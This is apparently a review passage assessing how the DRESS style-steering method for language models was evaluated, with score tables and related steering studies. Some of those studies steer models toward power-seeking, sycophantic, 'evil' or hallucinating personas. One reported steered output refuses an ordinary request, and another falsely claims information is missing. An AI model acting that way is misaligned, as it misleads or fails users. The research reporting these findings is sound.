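The classifier learns from the same kind of data as the steering vector, so it can give text a higher score for any irrelevant difference that the vector has captured. Spelling may be one such difference, because the lines from the plays keep old forms such as "haue" and "vnkinde", which GPT-4's modern versions replace.

GPT-4's own habits may also affect the style score. Ma and colleagues print four steered Shakespearean answers in their main comparison, two from DRESS and two from ITI. All four begin with "Verily", which Shakespeare's characters rarely use to open a speech. A classifier trained on GPT-4's imitations might well score an answer higher for using the word.

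SI also treats style as all or nothing. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) points out that such classifiers cannot measure degrees of style. An answer with two archaic words counts as much as an answer written entirely in Shakespearean English if the classifier labels both as Shakespearean.

A classifier can also mistake subject matter for style. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, trained a classifier to recognise five nineteenth-century novelists and used it to grade imitations of them. It identified the author of real sentences with 87% accuracy. They call this kind of evaluation a reliable alternative to human assessment, but their only human check was "non-systematic". In that check, mentions of boys and the Mississippi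 counted in favour of the Mark Twain imitation, although these are subject matter rather than style. The DRESS pairs reduce this problem by giving the classifier the same answer in both styles.

Authorship-verification systems, which test whether the same person wrote two texts, would offer a check that does not depend on GPT-4's imitations. They can be harder to fool than human readers. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4o's imitations failed to fool established systems, and another that reported success rates of up to 78% for more strategic attacks.

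### Semantic preservation

An SP of 0.733 is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues don't report what a perfect restyling would score, or what an answer to a different question would score. It does not mean that 73.3% of the meaning survived. Embeddings also respond to wording, so a faithful Shakespearean version would probably score below 1 because of its style alone.

Pauli and colleagues show how badly this can mislead. For each source sentence in their test set, they created one version that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that changes the style less but introduces a deliberate error. For the source sentence "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", for example, the faithful version has the two presidents strengthening "important ties over lunch", while the faulty one has the Chinese president lunching with "the Brazilian first lady". The faulty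 version is closer in wording to the original.

Three people rated each of the 500 samples for content, and they agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.768 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Embedding similarity had an average correlation of 0.62 with human ratings on five earlier datasets, but 0.01 on the new test set. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, given the source sentence, the requested style and the rewritten version, reached 0.82.

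Pauli and colleagues designed the test to be hard for similarity measures, and they used an embedding model other than BGE. Real steering methods may combine heavy restyling with faithful content less often than the test does. But DRESS aims for that combination, so a benchmark needs to be able to identify it. Among methods that preserve content equally well, SP would tend to give the highest score to the one that changed the wording least.

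Style can also raise the score. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) compares human texts with imitations that a model wrote from summaries of their content. Imitations scored slightly higher on similarity to the originals when the model was given more examples of the author's writing, and the paper suggests this may be because they matched the author's word choice and phrasing. In DRESS the comparison text is plain, so the same effect would lower a Shakespearean answer's score.

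Researchers could use existing data to estimate the missing ceiling, which is the BGE similarity a faithful restyling would score. *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) tested style transfer on 1,293 Shakespearean sentences with human-aligned modern counterparts, and the average similarity within those pairs would roughly give the ceiling. Pairing each unedited response with a steered answer to a different question would give the floor. DRESS's score of 0.733 would be nearly perfect if the ceiling were 0.75, but would leave much more room for improvement if it were 0.95.

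### Fluency score

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the unedited model, so archaic language tends to raise it. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) studies models trained on text from different periods. It uses a model's perplexity on text from its own period to measure fluency, and its perplexity on text from other periods to measure how specific the model is to its own. Good Shakespearean English should therefore have high perplexity under an ordinary chat model.

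The unedited response has an advantage on this measure because the model wrote it by choosing the most probable token at every step. The further an edit moves the answer from that text, the higher the answer's perplexity is likely to be, even if the new sentences are grammatical. If a steered answer had a perplexity of 9 instead of 4.5, its fluency score would fall from 0.40 to 0.31.

*How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) separates the effect of old language on perplexity from other causes by dividing each historical text's perplexity by that of a modernised version with the same meaning. It also measures how much perplexity drops when a short label such as "Italian text from 1687" is placed before the text. DRESS could use a similar correction by computing perplexity after an instruction to write like Shakespeare. The model would then assign higher probability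 to archaic words, so high perplexity would mainly reflect clumsy ones.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing either. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) notes that repetitive text can score well, and that punctuation and length affect the result. It proposes a score that rewards variety:

$$\frac{(\mathrm{Dist}_2)^2}{\ln \mathrm{PPL}},$$

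where $\mathrm{Dist}_2$ measures how varied the text's two-word sequences are. A method that kept repeating the same archaic phrase would lose points under this formula, but it could gain them under FS.

### Overall assessment

SP and FS tend to be higher when the answer stays close to the unedited one. Only SI favours a change, and it stops rising once the classifier accepts the answer. OA therefore favours the smallest edit that the classifier accepts, and the resulting answer may be less Shakespearean than a reader would like.

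OA also multiplies averages over the whole test set, which can hide how the three qualities combine in individual answers. Suppose one of two answers passes as Shakespearean but has a similarity of only 0.4 to its unedited response, while the other is still plain and has a similarity of 1. SI is then 0.5 and SP is 0.7, so their product is 0.35. Multiplying within each answer first gives 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. The second calculation is stricter because an answer that never changed style adds nothing to the score, even if it preserves meaning. The two calculations differ little when SI is close to 1, as it is for DRESS on Shakespeare.

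### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 sees the question and the steered answer but not the unedited response, so its rating cannot measure whether steering preserved the meaning. A judge that favours complete responses could rate ITI's guesses about tourist attractions above DRESS's request for more information, although SP should penalise the guesses.

GPT-4 also wrote many of the target-style training answers, so it may give high ratings to answers that resemble its own version of Shakespearean English. Another model, or a human expert on the plays, might detect clichés that GPT-4 misses.

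In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) looked for a related bias using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of the exercises. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose whether Queneau's version, in English translation, or GPT-4's better matched the named style. Without author labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and the models chose it 49.4% of the time, so the models as a group did not favour machine-written text.

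People chose GPT-4's version 13.7 percentage points more often when the label attributed it to Queneau than when the label was accurate, and models chose it 34.3 points more often. Ma and colleagues' rating prompt does not name the author of the answer, so this bias shouldn't affect DRESS. The experiment does not rule out self-preference in GPT-4, because it averages over 13 judges. People and models may also have disagreed about individual passages even though their averages were similar.

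Model judges also become less accurate as differences in style become subtler. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, gave judges a reference text and asked which of two others was closer to it in style. GPT-4.1 was right 96.1% of the time when the wrong option was a different kind of writing, such as an email instead of a story, but only 80.7% of the time when both options were the same kind of writing by different authors.

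GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 67.8% when a language model had written both options, one with a sample of the author's writing to imitate and one without. This was not significantly better than the 63.1% accuracy of BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. GPT-4 should easily tell Shakespearean English from modern English, but ranking several methods that all produce mock-Elizabethan answers is closer to the hardest of these tests. Combining several measures worked better than using any one alone.

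### Which human readers?

Tran and colleagues found that people and a model judge, GPT-4.1, both preferred the steering method to a trained rival. They showed each of 70 pairs of rewritten Reddit posts to three people, who preferred the steering method in 61.6% of judgments, excluding ties. GPT-4.1 preferred it 71.2% of the time on the full test set. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the human study used the shortest examples, but the model judge may exaggerate differences between systems even when it correctly identifies the better one.

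Human readers often disagree about literary style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers with training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to compare imitations of 50 well-known authors, some written by trained writers and others by prompted AI models. The trained readers agreed moderately on which imitation was more faithful to the author's style, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa among general readers was only 0.10.

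The trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations, while the general readers had no significant preference. A human study of DRESS would therefore need readers who know Elizabethan drama or the Chinese novel well. They would also need to see the unedited response beside the steered one to judge whether the meaning had changed.

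## How much style is gained, and how much meaning is lost?

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, at least 97% of DRESS's answers in both languages were classified as being in the target style, and their average similarity to the unedited responses was 0.71 in Chinese and 0.73 in English. DRESS had the best overall score on both benchmarks. Its lead was large on *Dream of the Red Chamber* and small on Shakespeare, and nearly all of that lead came from the token-level factor $\gamma$.

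The comparison doesn't include a score for the unedited model, so the gain in style can't be calculated. In English, the unedited model would probably score close to zero, because the classifier learned to reject ordinary answers. Its score in Chinese is less certain, because it sometimes replied in a mildly old-fashioned register when a test question quoted the novel.

### Scores on *Dream of the Red Chamber*

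The tables give style intensity (SI), semantic preservation (SP), the fluency score (FS) and the overall assessment (OA), which is the product of the other three. All four are multiplied by 100. GPT-4's rating is out of 10. The edited model is Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

| Method | SI | SP | FS | OA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRESS | 97.0 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 29.1 | 7.96 |
| DRESS without $\gamma$ | 89.0 | 70.9 | 37.8 | 23.8 | 7.71 |
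| Fine-tuning | 85.3 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 7.19 |
| Truth Forest | 99.0 | 69.7 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 6.96 |
| Few-shot prompting | 93.0 | 66.2 | 36.8 | 22.7 | 7.48 |
| ITI | 84.7 | 70.3 | 36.7 | 21.8 | 7.64 |
| Representation engineering | 58.5 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 16.7 | 5.64 |
| Mean-centring (paired version) | 77.5 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 15.5 | 5.63 |

Truth Forest has the highest style intensity, with almost all its answers passing the style classifier, but its fluency is poor. Its average fluency score of 33.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.0, compared with 3.9 for DRESS's average. GPT-4 rated Truth Forest sixth of the eight methods, so its answers were not good imitations despite passing the classifier.

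Representation engineering has the opposite problem. It is nearly as fluent as DRESS, but the classifier rejected more than 40% of its answers. These results are probably connected, because text that the unedited model would have written anyway gets a higher fluency score.

DRESS is the only method that does well on both measures. Its overall score is 1.24 times that of fine-tuning, the best baseline. That ratio is the product of 1.14 for style, 1.06 for fluency and 1.03 for meaning. Compared with ITI, the factors are 1.15 for style, 1.16 for fluency and 1.01 for meaning. Ma and colleagues designed DRESS to protect meaning, yet on this benchmark its meaning-preservation score (SP) is only half a point above ITI's.

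### Scores on Shakespeare

| Method | SI | SP | FS | OA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRESS | 99.5 | 73.3 | 39.6 | 28.9 | 8.85 |
| DRESS without $\gamma$ | 99.0 | 71.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 | 8.63 |
| Truth Forest | 99.3 | 70.8 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 8.73 |
| Few-shot prompting | 98.0 | 69.9 | 37.8 | 25.9 | 8.58 |
| ITI | 99.5 | 70.5 | 36.3 | 25.5 | 8.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 24.5 | 8.08 |
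| Mean-centring (paired version) | 94.5 | 71.5 | 35.3 | 23.9 | 8.26 |
| Representation engineering | 94.5 | 65.2 | 34.3 | 21.1 | 6.91 |

The classifier labels at least 94.5% of each method's answers as being in the target style, so the ranking depends largely on meaning and fluency. DRESS scores highest on both. Its semantic preservation (SP) score is 2.8 points above ITI's, but without knowing what a faithful restyling would score, it is hard to tell whether a reader would notice the difference.

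Ma and colleagues suggest that the Chinese task is harder because the novel mixes classical and vernacular language, relies on cultural references and is unlike most of the model's training text. The baselines also rank differently on the two tasks. Mean-centring has the second-highest SP on Shakespeare and the lowest on the novel, and fine-tuning is the best baseline in Chinese but the fourth-best in English.

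### ITI against prompting

Ma and colleagues conclude that most older editing methods cannot match few-shot prompting, in which the model receives an instruction and three sample sentences in the target style. Whether ITI matches it depends on the measure. Prompting scores higher on overall assessment, by 0.9 points in Chinese and 0.4 in English. GPT-4 rated ITI higher by 0.16 in Chinese, but the English ratings were effectively tied, with ITI ahead by 0.02.

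In Chinese, the classifier accepted 93.0% of the prompted answers but only 84.7% of ITI's. This gap strongly affects OA, but the classifier only accepts or rejects each answer, and GPT-4 may have rated ITI's successful answers as more convincing.

The wording of the Chinese prompt probably also lowered prompting's SP somewhat. It instructed the model to suppose that it was a character in the novel, which can change the content of an answer as well as its style. The English prompt only instructed the model to answer in the language of Shakespeare's plays. SP measures how well an answer keeps the content of the model's ordinary answer, and neither prompt included an instruction to keep that content.

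### What the answers look like

In the tourist-attraction example, the responses from the unedited model and DRESS were both requests for more information, while the response from ITI was an invented answer.

ITI can also add so much style that it obscures the content. One user asked the model to schedule a meeting with their boss for next Monday at 2 p.m., and the unedited model's reply was a single plain sentence of agreement. The ITI reply was a promise to "set the tabernacle of our conferreance" and a recommendation of "the potations of wisdom". The DRESS reply gave the right day and hour, but it put the meeting with "thy eminence", which seems to refer to the user rather than the boss.

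When asked to recommend a laptop, the unedited model listed five product lines and some review sites. DRESS kept three of the five and left out the sites. ITI also described three, but it called the ThinkPad's processor "slow and methodical", a fault the unedited model had not mentioned.

DRESS changes the content of answers as well as their style, particularly when the question comes from the novel. In one test question, a character asks whether a painting should show only the garden or the people as well. The unedited model answered that it depended on the purpose of the picture. With either DRESS or ITI, the model answered that the people should be included. In another question, someone teases a young woman that Second Master Lian is in love with her and wants her as a concubine. The unedited model, speaking as the woman, replied that her heart already belonged elsewhere. Both edited versions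 left this out and added that the old lady of the house would never allow the match.

Ma and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples cannot show how often each kind of error occurs. The published scores also combine literary and everyday questions. If the literary questions encourage role-play, DRESS may preserve meaning better in everyday conversation than it does on average.

### What the token-level factor contributes

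Removing $\gamma$ leaves a constant edit in each head's style subspace. In Chinese, this lowers DRESS's overall score from 29.1 to 23.8, compared with 23.5 for fine-tuning, the best baseline. On Shakespeare, it lowers the score from 28.9 to 26.9, compared with 26.8 for Truth Forest, the best baseline there. So $\gamma$ accounts for 5.3 points of DRESS's 5.6-point lead in Chinese and 2.0 points of its 2.1-point lead in English.

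Ma and colleagues report that $\gamma$ improves all metrics, but SP in Chinese falls slightly, from 70.9 to 70.8. Style and fluency in Chinese do improve.

The effect is surprisingly large, given that a typical $\gamma_i$ may be only about 0.09. Perhaps the gap between each head's output and the target average lies mostly within the style subspace, or small adjustments add up across 64 heads. Or $\gamma$ may make the edit stronger on average, in which case raising $\lambda$ in the simpler version might recover some of the loss. Ma and colleagues do not mention retuning $\lambda$ for the ablation. However, a uniformly stronger edit would usually reduce fluency, and fluency rose with $\gamma$.

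Results from StyliTruth, a related method, give some support for adapting the edit to each token. When Shen and colleagues removed its token-level adjustment, its overall score in the Chinese style fell from 15.5 to 10.8. This is weaker evidence for DRESS's particular $\gamma$, because StyliTruth uses a different formula and also edits for truthfulness.

### Another model and another set of questions

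Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B, with ITI and prompting as the only baselines.

| Style and method | SI | SP | FS | OA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, DRESS | 85.3 | 71.1 | 41.4 | 25.1 | 7.53 |
| Chinese, ITI | 82.0 | 68.1 | 37.9 | 21.2 | 7.25 |
| Chinese, prompting | 38.8 | 71.4 | 38.1 | 10.6 | 5.44 |
| Shakespeare, DRESS | 100 | 75.0 | 43.7 | 32.7 | 9.14 |
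| Shakespeare, ITI | 99.5 | 73.2 | 43.1 | 31.4 | 9.08 |
| Shakespeare, prompting | 99.8 | 69.1 | 40.6 | 28.0 | 8.85 |

DRESS leads again, but its advantage over ITI on Shakespeare shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.3. ITI now beats prompting on both overall measures in both languages. Prompting fails on the Chinese novel, probably because Llama-3 saw little text of that kind in training. Prompting has the highest Chinese SP of the three methods, at 71.4, but this is because most of its answers didn't change style.

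In an independent test, Shen and colleagues built the style vectors from the same contrast pairs and edited the same Qwen model, but asked it questions from TruthfulQA.

| Style and method | SI | SP | FS | OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, DRESS | 98.8 | 48.8 | 21.7 | 10.5 |
| Chinese, ITI | 97.5 | 34.8 | 22.8 | 7.7 |
| Shakespeare, DRESS | 97.5 | 81.5 | 25.6 | 20.4 |
| Shakespeare, ITI | 98.8 | 75.9 | 25.1 | 18.8 |

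DRESS still beats ITI in both languages, but its overall score in Chinese is 10.5, down from the original 29.1, and its SP has fallen from 70.8 to 48.8. In English, SP is higher than before and fluency is much lower. The questions differ and the settings may too, so these results cannot establish that either set of scores is wrong, but they do show that an SP of about 70 is not a fixed property of the method. In the same table, a baseline that derives its steering vector from a prompt has an overall score of 15.3, well above DRESS's score in Chinese.

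### Steering with about 40 examples

Thousands of contrast pairs are hard to collect for an unusual style, so Ma and colleagues rebuilt DRESS for the Chinese novel using smaller samples of the training data.

| Training data | SI | SP | FS | OA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,089 pairs | 97.0 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 29.1 | 7.96 |
| 50% | 97.0 | 71.1 | 41.3 | 28.5 | 8.02 |
| 10% | 98.3 | 70.0 | 40.5 | 27.9 | 7.88 |
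| 1% (about 40 pairs) | 96.5 | 69.0 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 7.82 |

With about 40 pairs, DRESS keeps nearly all of its style intensity and mainly loses fluency. It still scores above prompting with three examples (22.7) and with about 40 (22.6). Adding examples lowered the style intensity of prompting from 93.0 to 83.8, so the model used them poorly.

The result also suggests that DRESS can work reasonably well with a crude ranking of attention heads. If the researchers kept their usual 4:1 split, they had only about 16 answers for validating the probes. Each probe's accuracy could then take only 17 values, so many of the 1,600 heads must have tied.

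### How certain are the differences?

None of Ma and colleagues' tables has error bars, but rough margins for style intensity can be estimated from the number of answers. With 400 answers, a score of 97% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, and a score of 85% has a margin of about 3.5 points. DRESS's 12-point lead over ITI on the Chinese novel is far too large to be sampling noise. On Shakespeare, the half-point difference between DRESS with and without $\gamma$ amounts to two answers.

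Measuring the noise in the other measures requires the spread of individual scores, which the tables omit, but the experiment with less training data gives some idea of it. Halving the training set raised GPT-4's rating by 0.06, and cutting it to a tenth raised style intensity by 1.3 points. Discarding data is unlikely to have improved the method, so differences of this size mean little. On Shakespeare, GPT-4 rated DRESS only 0.12 higher than Truth Forest.

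Shen and colleagues' test may be even smaller. Their style intensities are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that they scored only 80 answers per style. Tran and colleagues do report uncertainty for their human study, in which readers' preference for steering was 61.6% (95% interval 53.3% to 69.7%).

If tuning on the test questions inflated the scores, error bars would not show it. Rerunning the same edit would give the same text, but a different sample of contrast pairs could change which heads are selected and the steering vectors. The two models date from early 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Ma and colleagues had not tested models with more than 100 billion parameters.

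### Raising the strength and adding heads

Ma and colleagues varied the edit strength of DRESS and ITI on the Chinese benchmark. For both methods, the overall score first rises as more answers take on the target style, then falls as meaning and fluency get worse. DRESS scores higher at every strength and loses less meaning and fluency as the strength grows.

Comparing DRESS and ITI at the same strength setting is misleading, because a strength of 3 means three times the mean difference in DRESS and three standard deviations in ITI. A fairer plot would put style intensity on one axis and semantic preservation on the other, to show which method keeps more meaning for the same amount of style.

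Ma and colleagues also varied the number of edited heads. As the number grows, DRESS stays fairly stable, whereas ITI's meaning preservation and fluency decline markedly. They credit the style subspace, which filters out irrelevant parts of each head's output. A simpler explanation is that the two methods measure edit strength in different units. ITI's edit is proportional to the standard deviation of a head's outputs, while DRESS's is proportional to the difference between the two styles. Suppose a low-ranked head's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 in each style, and the two styles' averages differ by only 0.2. At strength 3, ITI moves the output by about 3.0, while DRESS without $\gamma$ moves it by at most 0.6. Adding low-ranked heads would therefore disturb the model much more under ITI, even if the subspace filtered out nothing.

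Li and colleagues' original experiments also suggest this, since ITI needed a much lower strength when they edited every head. Retuning the strength for each number of heads would distinguish between the two explanations. Shen and colleagues found that StyliTruth's scores also fell as they edited more heads, so using a subspace does not always prevent the decline.

### Choosing a strength for each text

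A steering strength that suits one question may be too weak or too strong for another. Tran and colleagues tested different strengths when they edited Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream to rewrite Reddit posts. The match with the target author's style peaked at a strength of about 0.5, and similarity in meaning dropped sharply beyond that.

They then let the strength differ from post to post. Their search raises the strength until the text starts repeating itself or fails to end, then lowers it and looks for the best value in the remaining range. It favours strong edits but penalises those that push the model's word probabilities far from their usual values. The search matched the peak style score of 0.48 while keeping a meaning similarity of 0.69, a better combination than any fixed strength achieved. It requires several trial generations for each post.

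### Varying the strength during generation

The right strength can also change within a single answer. Once a model has written "thou" and "hast", those words are part of its input, and it may continue in the same register with little further steering. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) compares several ways of scheduling the steering. The researchers steered the outputs of all the attention heads in Mistral 7B towards another language, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal English.

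Steering only the first token usually failed. In one test, the model was supposed to answer in Italian and began correctly with "Due", meaning "two". Without further steering, it continued in English with "to the arid climate". A constant strength of 1 produced a proper Italian answer, but a strength of 4 produced nonsense, "Deserto, il piùo, il piùo' e il più caldo?". Reducing the strength steadily to zero over the answer kept most of the effect and did less damage to fluency, though the best starting strength still differed between properties.

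Dynamic Activation Composition chooses the strength at every token.

1. Compute the next-token probabilities without steering, and again with a strength of 2.
2. From each list, keep the most probable tokens up to a set share of the total probability, such as 0.5, and pool the two selections.
3. Rescale both sets of probabilities over the pooled tokens so that each sums to one. Call the results $\tilde p$ (unsteered) and $\tilde p^{\Delta}$ (steered).
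4. Set the strength for this token to

$$\alpha_i = \min\left(\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \tilde p^{\Delta}),\; 2\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is large when steering would change the choice of word and close to zero when it would not. Suppose the pooled tokens at the start of an answer are "you" and "thou". The unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and strong steering reverses these. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$, so the edit is strong. After "thou", the pooled tokens might be "art" and "are", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 unsteered and 0.95 and 0.05 steered. The divergence is then about 0.02, so the edit is very weak.

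In experiments by Scalena and colleagues, the steering strength fell sharply after the first few tokens. When they steered a model toward a particular language and toward unsafe or informal answers at the same time, the dynamic method gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases. It is slower than a constant edit because it requires extra passes through the model for every token.

The experiments did not measure whether meaning survived, and one of the formality examples suggests that it may not have. For the sentence "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you", the unedited model's reply began with an offer to ask. A constant formal edit of strength 4 produced "Upon having having having having". The dynamic version produced a fluent, formal reply, but it was a refusal, stating that making such inquiries was "not within the purview of this text".

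DRESS's $\gamma$ also changes from token to token, but it depends on the position of each head's output, not on the expected effect on the next word. The steering strength stays near $\lambda$ even when the model is already writing in Shakespeare's style. If literary register behaves like language, DRESS may be editing later tokens more than necessary.

### Edits that draw attention away from needed words

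Strong steering can damage an answer by changing which earlier tokens the model consults. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in query-space steering, which adds a vector $r$ to a head's query, the vector that the head matches against the key of each earlier token. If $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, $d$ the length of the query and $\lambda$ the edit strength, the score that determines token $j$'s attention weight changes by

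$$\frac{\lambda\,\langle r, k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Raising attention scores moves attention between tokens only if some scores rise more than others. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, they receive 88% and 12% of the attention. Lowering the first score by 1 and raising the second by 1 gives them 50% each.

Luo and colleagues call the smallest group of tokens that receives 80% of a head's attention its focus tokens, and the rest its tail tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, a head usually had fewer than 30 focus tokens. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking at strength 4 moved at least ten percentage points of attention from focus tokens to tail tokens in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generated token as one case.

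On 100 arithmetic word problems, steering at strength 5 reduced the model's accuracy from 75% to 53%. In 11% of its answers, the steered model wrongly claimed that information was missing. For example, when asked for the total cost of Ashley's $15 pizza delivery with a tip of one fifth, it replied that the problem did not give the cost of the pizza.

Their remedy, key-orthogonal projection (SKOP), removes the parts of the steering vector that cause this shift. It collects the differences $\Delta k$ between the keys of focus and tail tokens on 4,000 ordinary prompts and forms the matrix

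$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta k\,\Delta k^{\top}\right].$$

The leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the directions along which the two groups of keys differ most. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, SKOP replaces the steering vector with

$$\tilde r = (I - UU^{\top})\,r.$$

It does this only at the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the balance most, and steers the others as before. Attention can still move within each group, and Luo and colleagues suspect that most of the useful steering works this way. On the same 100 problems, accuracy recovered to 70% and false claims of missing information fell to 1%, while the power-seeking score barely changed, from 2.50 to 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4. The corrected model calculated Ashley's total as $18, then added a remark about building "strategic influence and wealth".

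Luo and colleagues also ran a control that DRESS lacks. They shortened the original vectors to the same length as the projected ones without changing their direction. Both sets of vectors were about equally effective at steering towards truthfulness, but average accuracy on commonsense and arithmetic questions was 62.6% with the projected vectors and 36.4% with the shortened ones. The benefit therefore came from removing particular directions rather than from making a smaller edit.

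These results apply only indirectly to style edits on head outputs, which can change attention only in later layers. Luo and colleagues did not measure that change, but they included ITI as a baseline, and it reduced accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark from 75.2% to 20.6%. They applied ITI to every head and chose its strength only for its steering effect, so editing 64 heads for style should do less harm.

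Steering is especially risky with long inputs. When Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks, its accuracy at finding a fact in the text fell from 99.5% with 1,000 tokens of context to 72.6% with 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, the unsteered model scored 97.8% and SKOP scored 88.2%. The test questions that Ma and colleagues print are only a sentence or two long, so this kind of failure might not show up in DRESS's scores.

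## Do a few attention heads control style?

Ma and colleagues found style-sensitive heads in every layer of the 14-billion-parameter chat model they edited, and DRESS steers 64 of them. Izawa and colleagues found that three heads in a single layer produce much of a persona in each of two smaller models. Both findings could hold in the same model, because the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' probes depends on what a classifier can detect in a head's output, while Izawa and colleagues' score depends on how much the head adds to the residual stream. But Izawa and colleagues studied traits such as humour and passion, and nobody knows whether three heads would also be enough for Shakespearean English.

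### Probe accuracy in every layer

Ma and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the probes in each layer and found that no layer stood out. Within each layer, the probes on some heads were much more accurate than the rest. They conclude that the model represents style both in shallow layers, which they associate with relations between words, and in deep ones, which they associate with reasoning and choosing the output. They take these results as support for selecting individual heads.

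This even spread is not very surprising, since heads in every layer can pick up obvious cues such as "thou".

### From persona prompts to one layer

Izawa and colleagues studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). For each persona they used five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. One pair for humour consists of an instruction to respond like a stand-up comedian and a neutral instruction to respond as a professional assistant. The model answered 20 questions under every prompt, giving 200 answers per persona.

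The persona vector is the average activation over the target answers minus the average over the neutral ones, taken across all tokens of each answer. The two sets of answers can differ in content, unlike DRESS's contrast pairs. A comedian's advice on recycling includes jokes that the assistant's advice lacks, and the vector may reflect some of that difference in content.

They computed this vector at the input and output of every attention block and MLP and compared the directions using cosine similarity. In Qwen, the persona's direction in the residual stream changes gradually at first, turns sharply when the attention block in layer 20 adds its output, and then stays nearly constant. In Llama, the sharp turn comes at layer 14. The direction of the average activations on answers to 1,000 ordinary questions did not turn sharply at the same layers, although Qwen's showed a weaker version of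 the pattern.

Steering experiments identified the same layers. With neutral prompts and an edit strength of 2.5, adding the persona vector to the attention output had a large effect at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. For hallucination in Qwen, the most effective layer was 19. Editing MLP outputs had little effect.

### The head contribution score

The next step is to find which heads in that layer produce the persona vector. Let $\bar\delta_i$ be the mean difference between target and neutral outputs at head $i$, and $W_i$ the head's slice of the output matrix. The persona vector for the whole attention block is

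$$a = \sum_i W_i\bar\delta_i,$$

and the contribution score of head $i$ is

$$s_i = \langle W_i\bar\delta_i,\; a\rangle.$$

A head scores highly if it adds a long vector that points the same way as the block's total. The scores sum to $\lVert a\rVert^2$, so dividing by that number gives each head's share. Here is a toy layer with three heads, where $a = (4, 1)$:

| Head | What it adds, $W_i\bar\delta_i$ | Score | Share |
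|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 16 | 94% |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 5 | 29% |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −4 | −24% |

In layer 20 of Qwen, heads 3, 5 and 28 had consistently high scores across the personas. In layer 14 of Llama, heads 24, 30 and 32 did. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. For hallucination in Qwen, they steered heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19. Ranking the heads by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each contribution, picked out the same ones. The lists for Llama include both a head 0 and a head 32, but each layer has only 32 heads, so it is worth checking the head numbers against the code before reusing them.

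### Steering and removing the heads

Steering any one of these heads at a strength of 7.5 strengthened the persona, though the most effective head varied by persona. Heads with higher contribution scores tended to have larger effects.

That association is partly a result of the method. Each head's steering vector is its own mean difference, so at a fixed strength, heads with larger differences get larger edits. A larger difference also tends to raise a head's contribution score. Researchers could test whether the high-scoring heads are special in any other way by giving every head an edit of the same length in the residual stream.

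Izawa and colleagues also removed heads by setting their outputs to zero while a system prompt asked for the persona. In Qwen, they removed high-scoring heads from layers 20, 15 and 19, in that order. The persona weakened sharply, while coherence and factual knowledge held steady. Removing random heads did not weaken the persona, and removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18, where steering had done little, barely weakened it. The experiment shows that the model uses the high-scoring heads when it follows a persona prompt. Because the experiment covers several layers, the total drop is weak evidence about the effect of the three heads in layer 20 alone.

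Huang (2026) explains in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* why such experiments need careful controls. A head's output is never exactly zero in training, so removing a head may disrupt the model generally as well as remove that head's function. Comparing the chosen heads with others from the same layers helps to separate the two effects. When Huang removed heads from GPT-2 small one at a time, removing one of the five that mattered most for copying a word lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on new examples, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. But a larger rerun gave no clear evidence that the effect was specific to copying. Izawa and colleagues do not mention matching their random heads by layer.

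The results also depend on where the researcher sets the zeros. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the attention block's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. The effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those of correct removal (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

### Collapsing text and stable benchmarks

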